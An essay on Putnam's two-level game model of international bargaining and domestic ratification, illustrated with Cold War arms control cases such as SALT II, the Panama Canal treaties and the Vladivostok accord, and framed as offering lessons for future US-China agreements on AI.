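# Arms deals that leaders could not ratify at home: two-level games and their lessons for AI agreements

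## How a leader bargains abroad and at home at once

An arms control agreement is a deal between governments to limit, reduce or inspect weapons. The leader who negotiates one has to bargain both with the foreign government and with people on the leader's own side who can block the deal. These may be legislators, generals, party colleagues or allied governments. In June 1979, after years of talks, President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons, but the Senate never approved it. According to Woolf (2015), in *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, the treaty probably had too little support there, and Carter withdrew it from consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. American and Chinese leaders negotiating an agreement to limit artificial intelligence would also have to bargain both with each other and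 with their own sides.

The political scientist Robert Putnam set out the standard model of this double bargain, the two-level game, in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). He objected to theories that treat each state as a single actor with one interest, since the officials at the top usually disagree about what the national interest is. In his model, Level I is the bargaining between governments, and Level II is the bargaining inside each country over whether to accept the result. The leader takes part in both, and a concession that makes sense at one level may be ruinous at the other.

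Putnam separates bargaining abroad from ratification at home for clarity, but admits that they overlap in practice. Leaders sound out opinion at home before talks begin, and the expectation of a refusal can end talks before anyone votes. His example is the American attempt to trade arms to Iran for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the exchange, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public.

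### Ratification and the win-set

Ratification, in this model, means any decision at home that an agreement needs before it can take effect, such as a vote of the US Senate. In 1930, the prevailing reading of Japan's constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. Labour unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme have, in Putnam's sense, denied ratification to their government's deal with the International Monetary Fund. Heldt and Mello, in *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis*, count even public approval ratings as an informal kind of ratification. A ratifier is therefore anyone whose refusal can stop an agreement, and even a country without elections can have ratifiers.

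Both countries must accept the same text, so ratifiers can only approve or reject it. If they change a clause, the change counts as a rejection unless the other government agrees to it, and the leader must return to the international negotiation (Level I) to get that agreement.

Renegotiating a treaty can take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Many senators doubted that seismic instruments could measure the size of Soviet tests, and the Senate, without voting on the treaty, called for new talks on monitoring at the test sites. Those talks began in 1987 and produced new verification protocols in 1990, after which the Senate consented. Woolf writes that most analysts agree the protocols gave the United States more confidence in its ability to check compliance. The dispute over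 monitoring delayed ratification by nearly 15 years, though both governments had pledged to observe the limit in the meantime.

Ratifiers can only accept or reject a deal, so they compare it with the no-agreement outcome (what will happen if they refuse) rather than with an ideal deal. Putnam quotes a congresswoman who voted for the 1986 tax reform because the existing tax code worried her more than the bill did.

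People often disagree about what would happen without an agreement. In the fight over SALT II, doves disagreed about this among themselves. Doves are politicians who give more weight to reducing arms and their cost, while hawks give more weight to military advantage over the adversary. In February 1979 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a lobby of 7,000 scientists and engineers that favoured disarmament, published a newsletter titled *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves*. It included a statement by the campaign group Americans for SALT, which warned that failure to ratify would interrupt arms control and lead inevitably to more tension and more spending. The newsletter's lead article argued instead that senators could send the treaty back and tell the negotiators to try harder, and that both governments might quietly keep to the limits while they talked.

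About half of that argument proved correct. The two governments never reopened SALT II. But President Reagan, who opposed the treaty, pledged not to deploy forces that would undercut its central limits, and he kept that policy until 1985, when the treaty would have expired anyway. New talks led to a different treaty, START, in 1991. Senators deciding how to vote in 1979 could only guess at these outcomes.

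Putnam's central term is the win-set, the set of all agreements that a side's ratifiers would accept when the only alternative is no agreement. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

### Dividing 100 points

Putnam draws the simplest case as a line between two states, X and Y, on which every gain for one is a loss for the other. Suppose they have 100 points to divide. X's ratifiers need at least 40 and Y's need at least 35, which leaves at most 65 for X. Any division that gives X between 40 and 65 will therefore pass in both countries.

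Now Y's ratifiers raise their minimum to 50, perhaps because Y has begun to require a larger majority. The range for X's share shrinks to between 40 and 50, which rules out the divisions that gave Y the least. If the negotiators always settled in the middle of the range, Y's share would rise from 47.5 points to 55, without any change in Y's power or its diplomats' skill.

Y's ratifiers, pleased with this, raise their minimum again, to 65. X can now receive at most 35 points, five fewer than its own ratifiers need, so no division passes and both countries get the no-agreement outcome. The highest minimum that still allowed an agreement was 60, at which the only division both sides would ratify was 40 points to X and 60 to Y.

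A small win-set can improve a country's terms, because its negotiator can truthfully say that the people at home would never accept less. During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the US secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set also makes failure more likely. In the years before the Falklands War, ratifiers in Britain or Argentina rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and Putnam argues that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two countries' win-sets did not overlap.

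The advantage also exists only when the ratifiers are harder to satisfy than their leader. When they want a deal more than the leader does, and may remove the leader from office for refusing one, the foreign government gains the leverage. Putnam thinks American discontent over the Vietnam War affected the Paris settlement in this way.

A leader's own preferences can also block agreements that ratifiers would have passed. Putnam cites the Treaty of Versailles. In 1919, perhaps 80 percent of the Senate and of the American public favoured ratification with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted, but President Woodrow Wilson refused them. The real bargaining range may therefore be much narrower than the overlap of the win-sets.

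In the example above, everyone knows the numbers. If real negotiators did too, they would never bring home an agreement that was bound to fail. Failures happen because leaders misjudge ratifiers, above all those in the other country, and because each negotiator has a reason to exaggerate the resistance at home. But exaggeration also weakens the negotiator's position, because a government that doubts whether its partner can deliver will value the partner's promise less and ask for more in return. Ideally, a negotiator persuades the other side that the proposed deal is certain to pass and that one slightly more generous to them would probably fail. Putnam calls a win-set with such a sharp edge "kinky".

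### Broken promises of two kinds

Scholars of cooperation between states have mostly worried about cheating. A government might promise to limit its missiles, then build more because it gains by doing so and nobody can enforce the promise. Putnam calls this voluntary defection. He distinguishes it from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but cannot because ratifiers at home reject it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan was likewise unable to keep a promise about textiles that he had made to President Nixon.

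Governments that expect to deal with each other again have a strong reason not to cheat, because cheating would lose them future bargains. That reason does not help a leader who lacks the votes to ratify a deal. Even if breaking the promise would severely damage the leader's reputation, the promise may have little credibility. The foreign government also has trouble telling whether a leader broke a promise by choice or for lack of votes. A leader who has simply changed course can blame the legislature, and Putnam expects some to try.

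Roesch studied American and North Korean policy over North Korea's nuclear programme from 1994 to 2008 in *The Six-Party Talks*, and found Putnam's picture of a single decision at Level II too simple. He attributes the failure of several agreements in that period to changes in who the ratifiers on each side were and in what they would accept. He adds that a government that wants to accept a foreign offer its ratifiers oppose will try to get round them, and he describes involuntary defection as the failure of that attempt. Changes among ratifiers matter for arms control because its agreements run for years, through elections and changes of command, so a deal inside the win-set at signature may later fall outside it.

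### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam names three influences: the preferences and coalitions of people at home, the country's institutions, and the strategies of the negotiators.

Ratifiers who would lose little without an agreement accept fewer deals, which makes the win-set smaller. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have small win-sets for this reason, and so to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in those they do make. Publicity also tends to shrink the win-set, by drawing in people who have little to fear from failure, and Putnam gives this as one reason why professional diplomats value secrecy. Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, touring the country to rouse support for the Versailles Treaty, but he failed to get it ratified.

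Among institutions, the voting rule has the clearest effect on the win-set, because a two-thirds requirement almost always leaves a smaller one than a simple majority. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set, since a leader can count on more votes for more kinds of deal. Independence from domestic pressure also enlarges it but weakens the leader's bargaining position, because the envoy of an entrenched dictatorship can seldom say convincingly that public opinion rules out a concession.

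Negotiators want the other country's win-set to be as large as possible but have mixed motives about their own. They can enlarge their own win-set with side payments, which are concessions outside the agreement that win over a ratifier. Carter's White House, for example, offered public works projects, among other things, to senators who were wavering over the Panama Canal Treaty. A side payment works if it moves an undecided vote, whatever its value to the country as a whole. A leader can also shift votes on an unpopular measure by securing a benefit in the international negotiation (Level I) that domestic politics alone could not have produced, such as jobs from faster growth abroad. Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978.

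Tactics that shrink the win-set are harder to undo. A leader who warns the public of a "missile gap" looks resolute to the adversary but may later find that the same public will not accept a compromise.

### Issues on which everyone at home wants more, and issues that divide them

On some issues, everyone at home wants the same thing and disagrees only about how hard to push for it. Putnam calls these issues homogeneous and gives the SALT talks as an example. He reasons that Americans are unlikely to criticize their negotiator for cutting Soviet arms too deeply. Hawks and doves disagree about how much deadlock to risk for deeper cuts. On a homogeneous issue, each further gain in the international talks (Level I) improves the chances of ratification, and division at home makes a deal less likely because the hawks may vote it down.

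Other issues split people in different directions. Putnam gives the example of the Versailles Treaty, which some American opponents thought too harsh on the losers and others thought too lenient. Wilson could not have won everyone over by demanding more. A leader in this position may find silent allies in the other country, who want their own government to do what the foreigners are asking. Putnam also uses some arithmetic to show that the split itself can help the leader.

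A divided country can have more agreements open to it than a nearly united one. Suppose there are two possible agreements, A and B. In the divided country, 45 percent of ratifiers would accept only A, 45 percent would accept only B, and 10 percent would accept either but prefer B. Each agreement would get 55 percent against no agreement, so both are in the win-set. In the nearly united country, 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent would accept either, so only A is in the win-set.

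But this result depends on majority rule. If ratification required two-thirds, neither agreement would pass in the divided country, where each has 55 percent support, while agreement A would still pass unanimously in the other country. An American president who needs two-thirds of the Senate can therefore expect less help from divisions at home than Putnam's example suggests.

SALT II fits the uniform category only in part. FAS judged that doves privately thought the treaty "largely a sham" because it prevented hardly anything that either government wanted to do. Three senators, Mark Hatfield, George McGovern and William Proxmire, threatened on the Senate floor to withhold their support. FAS reported that they objected to the MX, a planned American land-based missile, and that cuts deep enough to make it unnecessary might win some of them back. *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*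 (1979), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that by July McGovern was wondering whether the administration would submit a list of weapons, including the MX, that it wanted in order to win support for the treaty. Jake Garn, a conservative and the treaty's leading opponent in the Senate, was meanwhile complaining that it legalised a new arms race.

Putnam is right about Soviet weapons, since none of these senators wanted the Soviet Union to keep more of them. But they disagreed about American weapons. A new missile that might satisfy a hawk could lose the vote of a dove, and a negotiator cannot solve that problem by winning more concessions from Moscow. Putnam allows for something like this when he notes that an arms agreement covering several kinds of weapon can set people at home against each other. According to the lead article of the FAS newsletter, the discontent offered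 an opportunity, because hawks worried by Soviet missiles and doves who wanted disarmament could both have voted for deeper cuts. The article conceded that the Soviet side seemed to have been the one to object to reductions, which suggests that Moscow would not have signed a treaty that might have united the Senate.

### The Senate's two-thirds rule

The president submits a signed treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee may report the treaty to the full Senate or decline to act. If it doesn't act, the treaty remains with the committee from one Congress to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). On the floor, senators vote on a resolution of ratification, which needs two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 100 senators vote, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block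 it. Amendments and conditions need only a simple majority.

A Senate reservation changes what the United States is obliged to do but not the treaty's text, so the president can ratify with it attached. If the Senate changes the text itself, the president must reopen negotiations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) explains. In 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, with nearly 30 conditions on how the United States would carry it out, none of which required renegotiation. Conditions thus soften Putnam's yes-or-no rule, as he concedes in a footnote.

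Strictly speaking, the Senate consents to a treaty and the president ratifies it. Rynearson, who used to draft treaty conditions for senators, stresses in *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process* that the president may still decline to ratify after the Senate consents, and that in a two-country treaty the foreign government must find the American action consistent with its own. Presidents also decide which agreements to submit as treaties; an executive agreement binds the country without the two-thirds Senate vote.

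The Senate rarely rejects a treaty outright. The National Archives, in *Panama Canal Treaty*, counted 1,523 treaties approved and 21 rejected as of 1999. Woolf cites an analyst's tally of 22 rejected and another 108 blocked by the Senate's refusal to vote, which suggests that the Senate blocks treaties more often by not voting than by voting them down. Of roughly 20 arms control agreements that the United States signed in the 60 years before 2015, the Senate voted down one, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. It held no vote on three others (SALT II, the Threshold Test Ban and, for a time, the Chemical Weapons Convention) when it would probably have rejected them. These figures leave out the agreements that presidents never attempted because they expected at least 34 senators, enough to block a treaty, to vote no.

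### Four views of weakness at home

In Putnam's model, a small win-set can help or hurt a leader, and scholars disagree about which effect matters more. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator with visibly tied hands can get better terms, a claim that later writers have modeled formally as the Schelling conjecture. Others argue that weakness at home mostly loses the deal, because foreign governments stop believing the leader's promises or ratifiers reject what the leader has signed. Some scholars treat approval as something a leader can buy with side payments, and ask how large the payments are and who receives them. Others take the bolder view that a leader can act abroad ahead of opinion at home and win the country over afterwards.

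## The case that weakness at home improves the terms

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later included in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the book that most later writers cite, Schelling considered negotiations in which more for one side means less for the other. There is usually a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal. Either side would retreat within that range rather than lose the agreement, and each knows this about the other. A negotiator therefore concedes only after coming to believe that the other side will not, and logic alone does not show where the two will settle. Schelling argued that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because the advantage goes to the side that can give up its own freedom to retreat.

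His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to trust his word. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $16,100 would now cost him $21,100 in all, more than it is worth to him. His claim has become true, and a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

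A legislature can bind a government as the bet binds the buyer. Schelling describes American officials negotiating over tariffs or foreign aid. If they are free to make the best deal they can, their partners may expect them to give way rather than end the talks. If Congress has fixed their position by law and clearly will not meet again in time to change it, the partners can see that the officials have nothing more to offer. The Schelling conjecture extends this reasoning to ratification. It holds that a negotiator whose ratifiers visibly demand more than the negotiator does should get better terms than one who can sign alone.

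Negotiators can also create such a constraint on purpose. In Schelling's example, union officials want $2 an hour and expect management to offer $1.60. They persuade their members that only incompetent officials would come back with much less than $2. Management can then see that the officials would lose their posts, or their control of the members, if they accepted less. Governments do something similar when they make public statements to rouse opinion against concessions before a conference.

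### What can go wrong with tied hands

The tactic works only if the other side can see the constraint, so a government that stakes its reputation on a position must do so publicly. A government that cannot point to public opinion at home may try to keep the talks secret. Schelling also thought that democratic and totalitarian governments would differ in their ability to tie themselves to public opinion.

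The constraint must also be hard for the other side to remove. In the house example, the seller could offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third person with nothing. Governments also try to influence each other's ratifiers. Putnam mentions Japanese officials who visit Congress and British diplomats who lobby Irish-American leaders to loosen the limits on what an American administration can do. In 1977 a negotiator for the International Monetary Fund went directly to Italy's unions and left-wing parties, which were resisting the Fund's demands for austerity. He then rewrote the proposal to stress long-term investment, without giving up the short-term demands. A hostile legislature gives its leader less leverage if foreigners would give up less by winning it over than by conceding the point in dispute.

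Both sides may commit themselves at the same time. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, and each can sign an offer that is absolutely binding. If the buyer signs at $16,000 while a letter the seller signed at $19,000 is already on its way, there is no sale, even though both would have gained from a sale at $17,500. Governments run the same risk when each has promised its own legislature something the other cannot give.

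### Panama and the 67 senators

American leaders used the tactic openly in the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warned about the need to win 67 senators, and Carter wrote personally to General Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, that further American concessions would seriously endanger ratification. Putnam takes both details from a history of the talks by Habeeb and Zartman.

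The warning was true. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two Panama Canal treaties by 68 votes to 32. Ratification required a two-thirds majority, so losing two votes would have defeated either one. Torrijos had good reason to take the senators seriously, and Carter could not have given away much more.

This does not prove that the Senate improved the American terms, because Putnam offers no evidence of what Torrijos could have got from a president who did not need the Senate's approval. Torrijos was constrained too, because he had to put the treaty to a plebiscite, and Putnam notes that public controversy seems to have reduced both sides' room for manoeuvre.

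Carter used a subtler version of the tactic before the Bonn economic summit of 1978. The other governments wanted him to lift controls on American oil prices, which Congress had long resisted. He first sent Senator Robert Byrd, the majority leader, to Bonn, and then discussed his political difficulties at length with the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. According to Putnam, this convinced Schmidt that it was politically impossible to lift the controls immediately but possible to lift them by 1981. Byrd was probably more convincing than any diplomat, because he was one of the people whose consent Carter needed. Schmidt learned from the visit both that he could not get more and that he could rely on what Carter was offering.

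### How hawkish a legislature can be before it stops helping

Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a small win-set can rule out good agreements as well as bad ones. It is therefore not obvious whether a small win-set helps the negotiator, and several political scientists have built formal models to find out when it does.

Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, model an executive who negotiates a trade agreement that a more protectionist legislature must approve. They first assume there is no election. In that case, a protectionist legislature wins extra concessions from the foreign country, unless it is so protectionist that the foreign government would rather have no agreement than concede what the legislature wants.

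They then add an election, after which the executive can no longer predict exactly what the legislature will accept. As divisions within the government grow, ratification becomes more likely to fail and the expected agreement becomes more protectionist. The executive also loses influence over the foreign country, contrary to the Schelling conjecture. The model concerns tariffs, but arms treaties raise the same difficulty whenever a leader signs before an election and seeks approval after it.

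Many early models allowed only one of the two negotiators to have a domestic constraint. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, gives one to each. When both sides know all the facts, a negotiator with a high constraint gets a better deal against a counterpart with a low or medium constraint than if neither were constrained, and the counterpart gets a worse one. The advantage therefore depends on the difference between the two countries' constraints. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, similarly finds that constraints on both sides lead to fairly even divisions. A government that tightens its own ratification rule cannot expect to gain if its partner does the same.

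*Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) applies the conjecture to two roughly equal economic powers. It argues that the European Union often did well against the United States because its institutions constrained its negotiators. Putnam gives the example of the Treaty of Rome, under which changing the common farm policy required the unanimous consent of the member governments. According to earlier work by Meunier, the terms of the Kennedy Round in the 1960s clearly favoured the six-member Common Market over a much stronger United States.

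Their explanation works only if ratifiers are stricter than the negotiator and their veto does not make agreement less likely. The second condition sets aside the main drawback of a veto. Some of the evidence they cite against explanations based on economic size also fits poorly with their own. The United States did better against the European Community in a 1986 dispute over feed grains than it did against Brazil in a dispute over computers. Bayard and Elliott, who studied American threats of trade retaliation between 1974 and 1994, found that the threats succeeded more often over time, especially against Europe. If European institutions reliably protected European negotiators, one would expect the reverse.

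Clark and colleagues also attribute part of the theoretical disagreement to the choice of model. Milner and Rosendorff used a standard formula for dividing the gains from a deal (the Nash bargaining solution) and found that the conjecture holds only under quite limited conditions. In earlier work, Clark and Duchesne used a model in which the two sides take turns making offers, with a different assumption about who knows what, and found a more robust effect.

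### When the other government cannot see the constraint

So far we have assumed that each side knows what the other's ratifiers would accept, but real negotiators seldom do. Putnam says the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries. He also quotes Snyder and Diesing, who studied decision-making in international crises and found that governments only occasionally tried to assess their opponents' internal politics, and did so badly.

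In a simple example, B makes A a single take-it-or-leave-it offer on how to divide 100 points. If the offer fails, both get nothing. A's legislature will accept no less than 60 points with probability *p*, and will otherwise accept 50. A knows which minimum applies, but B does not.

If B offers 60, the legislature approves in either case and B keeps 40 points. If B offers 50, it keeps 50 when the legislature is easy to satisfy and gets nothing when it is not, for an average of 50(1 − *p*). B does better by offering 60 only if 40 is greater than 50(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is greater than 0.2.

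| Chance that A's legislature needs 60 | B's average from offering 50 | What B offers A | A's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

When B thinks A's legislature is fairly likely to be demanding, B offers 60 points, and A gets them even if the legislature would have settled for 50. This is the most favorable case for the Schelling conjecture, since A profits from a constraint that may not exist. But when B thinks a demanding legislature is unlikely, B offers 50 and takes the risk. If A's legislature does need 60, there is no deal, even though B would have preferred giving 60 to getting nothing. A therefore does worse on average than if its legislature were certain to accept 50.

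This gives A a reason to exaggerate. A leader whose legislature would accept 50 gains ten points by persuading B that *p* is above 0.2, and can easily claim that the legislature is difficult. A leader whose legislature needs 60 has to say the same thing to get any deal. Since both give the same warning, B can't tell from it which leader it faces, and has reason to doubt even the honest one. Putnam notes that B may also exaggerate its doubt in the hope of a better offer.

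Proof of what the legislature needs would often help both of them. With *p* at 0.1, B keeps 45 points on average when it has to guess. With proof, it would keep 50 nine times in ten and 40 the other time, an average of 49. The leader with the demanding legislature would get 60 points instead of none. But if B puts *p* above 0.2, a leader with an easily satisfied legislature would lose ten points by revealing the truth, and so prefers to hide it.

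Tarar finds that this kind of uncertainty, called incomplete information, can produce the opposite of what the Schelling conjecture predicts. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing), the two sides reach agreement late, and the delay leaves both worse off than if neither had been constrained. Incomplete information can remove the advantage of a high constraint, though it does not always do so.

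Adding a second round to the example shows how delay can do this, although Tarar's own model is more elaborate and constrains both negotiators. Suppose A can refuse the first offer and wait for another, but a deal reached after waiting is worth a fifth less to both sides. B begins by offering 50. A leader with an easily satisfied legislature accepts, because 60 points after the delay would be worth only 48. A leader whose legislature needs 60 has to refuse. The refusal convinces B that the legislature needs 60, so B offers that much. After the delay, the deal is worth 48 to the constrained leader and 32 to B. Without any constraint, each would have received 50 immediately.

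In this version B makes the low offer first whenever *p* is below about 0.56, because a mistake no longer loses it the whole deal. The delay is convincing only because it greatly reduces the deal's value. If waiting reduced that value by a tenth instead of a fifth, 60 points later would be worth 54, and leaders with compliant legislatures would refuse the first offer as well. B could then conclude nothing from a refusal. A constrained leader may therefore have to endure a damaging deadlock to prove that the constraint is real.

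The effect of a domestic constraint also depends on who is uncertain about it. In *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, Iida (1993) separates a foreign government's uncertainty from uncertainty at home. If only the foreign government is uncertain, a constraint may or may not strengthen the negotiator, but it does not make ratification hard, because the home leader knows what will pass. If leaders are unsure what their own ratifiers will accept, they may sign agreements that then fail. Even so, Iida finds that constrained negotiators can do better on average than unconstrained ones. A treaty worth 60 points with a 90 percent chance of approval is worth 54 on average, more than a certain 50. A leader who feared a public defeat might still prefer the certain 50.

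Leaders can sometimes prove that an agreement would fail at home without letting the talks deadlock. Putnam suggests that a negotiator might submit a trial agreement for ratification to show that it will be rejected. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, examines a more lasting device, in which the negotiator chooses to give someone else at home a veto over the result. The veto holder may then block agreements that the negotiator wants. Mo finds that when the foreign country is unsure what the negotiator wants, the negotiator will withhold the veto from someone whose preferences are too far from the negotiator's own. But the negotiator will give it to a surprisingly wide range of other people, partly because doing so conveys information to the foreign country that the negotiator could not otherwise get across.

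A US president inherits the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties and cannot choose senators whose preferences are close to the president's own. Mo's result therefore applies better to constraints that a leader can design, such as a promise to seek the agreement of a particular committee or of the military chiefs.

### Ratifiers who hold out for a better deal

Putnam assumes that ratifiers compare a deal only with no agreement, but a more calculating legislator might vote against an acceptable treaty in the hope of getting a better one. In a footnote, Putnam calls this a reasonable reading of Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's resistance to the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but he leaves the possibility out of his theory.

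Humphreys builds a model around such ratifiers. Two negotiators take turns proposing an agreement. If the other negotiator accepts, the proposal goes to a ratifier on one side. If the ratifier refuses, the existing situation continues for another round and the talks resume. Delay hurts everyone, and everyone, including the ratifier, prefers any of the possible agreements to none.

Humphreys shows that a ratifier who prefers every possible deal to failure can matter a great deal, although on the usual account she should not, because her win-set excludes nothing. If she likes her own negotiator's proposal enough to turn down the foreign one and wait a round, the foreign negotiator must offer more to avoid the delay. In most cases her own negotiator then does better whichever side makes the first offer, and the foreign negotiator does worse.

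The ratifier's power comes from her patience. Humphreys gives formulas for two negotiators who divide a dollar, where the ratifier receives a small part of whatever the second negotiator wins. Suppose the first negotiator values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today, and the second, who is less patient, values it at 80 cents. Without a ratifier, the first negotiator can open by offering about 29 cents, and the second will accept. If there is a ratifier who values the next round's dollar at 95 cents, the opening offer more than doubles, to about 66 cents, because the first negotiator is in effect bargaining with the more patient ratifier.

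If the ratifier received nothing from either proposal, she would have no reason to hold out and no effect on the outcome. Humphreys argues that many earlier models left out the benefit of strategic ratifiers because they were built on the assumption that each person cares only about a private share. An arms treaty affects everyone in a country, so his assumption of shared benefits suits such treaties better.

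The benefit also depends on which question the ratifier and her negotiator disagree about. A negotiator gains from a ratifier who takes a more extreme position on the question that divides the two countries. The gain is smaller if she differs from her negotiator on a second question, about which the two negotiators agree, because the foreign side can then win her over with concessions that do her negotiator little good. Suppose a president wants deep cuts in the other side's missiles and a senator cares mainly about a separate scientific exchange. The foreign government might win the senator's vote by agreeing to the exchange, and keep its missiles.

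Humphreys does find some cases where a ratifier leaves both negotiators worse off. In one example, two very impatient negotiators bargain over two issues, and each would accept the other's favourite outcome rather than wait. Without a ratifier, one of them proposes a deal worth 9 points to the other and 10 to himself. With a patient ratifier, he has to adjust the deal to suit her, and it is worth only 8.3 to the other negotiator and 9.7 to himself. Humphreys treats these cases as exceptions that arise only when the negotiators are in a great hurry and there are few efficient ways to divide the gains.

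A more serious limit for arms control is the assumption that everyone is worse off without an agreement. Some senators have opposed arms treaties because they thought the country safer without them. Such a senator does not use a veto to bargain for better terms, since no terms the other country would accept are good enough. Humphreys confines his results to cases in which ratifiers dislike failure, and he attributes one contrary finding, from a later model by Tarar, to ratifiers in that model having something to fall back on if the talks collapsed. The Schelling conjecture is therefore strongest when the pivotal senator (the one whose vote decides whether a treaty reaches two-thirds) wants a better treaty rather than no treaty.

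### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 and agreed that each country could have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles (long-range missiles and heavy bombers). Up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with several warheads that strike separate targets. The interim agreement of 1972 had left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States, and Congress had responded with the Jackson amendment, which asked that a future treaty not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union.

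That request had most of the features that Schelling looked for. Congress had put it in a public law two years before the summit, where Soviet officials could read it. It also drew a line that was easy to defend, equality with the Soviet Union. Putnam remarks that other governments more readily believe in a sharp limit on what a leader can get ratified if it falls at what Schelling called a "prominent" solution, such as an even split. A president who claimed that the Senate would accept 2,400 delivery vehicles but not 2,300 might have been bluffing, but the claim that senators wanted the same number as the Soviet Union was far more believable.

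Brezhnev's concessions are consistent with the conjecture. Before the summit the two governments had discussed unequal totals, which would have given the Soviets more launchers and the Americans more missiles with multiple warheads. Ford's secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had been willing to negotiate on that basis. At Vladivostok Brezhnev accepted equal totals. He also dropped a long-standing demand for compensation for American aircraft based within reach of Soviet territory and for British and French nuclear forces.

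But in return, Ford gave up the cut in the largest Soviet missiles that American negotiators had wanted, and accepted a ceiling of 2,400, close to what the Soviet Union already had. The Pentagon also wanted equal numbers, so Ford might have asked for them without pressure from Congress. And Brezhnev had his own reasons to want an early success with a president who had been in office for just over three months. Congress probably helped Ford hold out for equality, since Kissinger's earlier flexibility suggests that the administration might otherwise have settled for something else. Its effect on Brezhnev is much less certain.

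Brezhnev also had ratifiers to satisfy. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recounts in his memoir *In Confidence* (1995) that Brezhnev argued by telephone from Vladivostok with his defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, who objected to equal ceilings that made no allowance for the American aircraft. Brezhnev overruled him. Because this dispute was private, Brezhnev had less evidence of his constraint to show Ford than Ford had in a published law. Brezhnev's ability to overrule Grechko also suggests that he was less tightly constrained than Ford, and Tarar expects the more tightly constrained side to gain in such cases.

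The two leaders had agreed on numbers before agreeing on what to count. American officials wanted to include a new Soviet bomber, known in the West as the Backfire, arguing that it could reach the United States. Soviet officials replied that it was a medium-range aircraft for use in Europe and Asia. The governments also disagreed about long-range cruise missiles, which the United States was developing. The accord limited air-launched missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Soviet negotiators read this limit as covering cruise missiles, while the Americans said it covered only ballistic missiles.

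Meanwhile, opinion in Washington was hardening. Senator Henry Jackson, who had led the demand for equality, complained that the ceilings were too high. In January 1976 Kissinger took a compromise on the Backfire and cruise missiles to Moscow, where Brezhnev offered to lower the overall ceiling. The new defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the compromise. Ford fell back on a proposal that postponed the hardest questions, and Brezhnev rejected it in March. By then Ronald Reagan was challenging Ford for the Republican nomination and attacking his policy towards the Soviet Union, usually called "détente". Ford stopped using the word, and in late March he lost the North Carolina primary.

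Two later models help explain this turn. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks in which one government may lose office, and whatever it signs before the election becomes the starting point for its successor. The threat of replacement can make agreement more likely or cause the talks to fail. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) finds that the supposed advantage of hawks can become a disadvantage when voters choose candidates based on what they expect them to do in future. Hawks may then turn down deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases they accept worse terms than doves would.

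In 1974 Brezhnev could meet Congress's main demand by accepting equal numbers, though he had to overrule his defence minister to get the accord. By the spring of 1976 Ford needed terms that would satisfy the Pentagon and survive Reagan's attacks, and it was no longer clear that any Soviet concession would be enough. The pattern resembles Milner and Rosendorff's result, in which a moderately hawkish legislature helps the negotiator but deeper divisions and an approaching election make failure more likely. Brezhnev had little reason to overrule his minister again for a president who might soon be gone. Ford left office in January 1977 without a treaty.

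## The case that weakness at home loses the deal

A government that signs an arms treaty usually gives something up before it knows whether the treaty will take effect. It shows its adversary what it would accept, and it may have to overrule its own generals, as Brezhnev did at Vladivostok. If the other country's ratifiers then refuse, it cannot easily undo either step. A cautious government might therefore offer less to a leader who may be unable to get the treaty ratified, or wait for a successor who can.

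Putnam accepts Schelling's point that the separation of powers strengthens American negotiators. He adds that it also makes involuntary defection more likely and potential partners "warier" of dealing with the United States. Between 1985 and 1987, for example, the West Germans feared that President Reagan would be politically unable to carry out any promise to cut the US budget deficit, however sincere. Putnam calls this fear a key obstacle to Western economic coordination.

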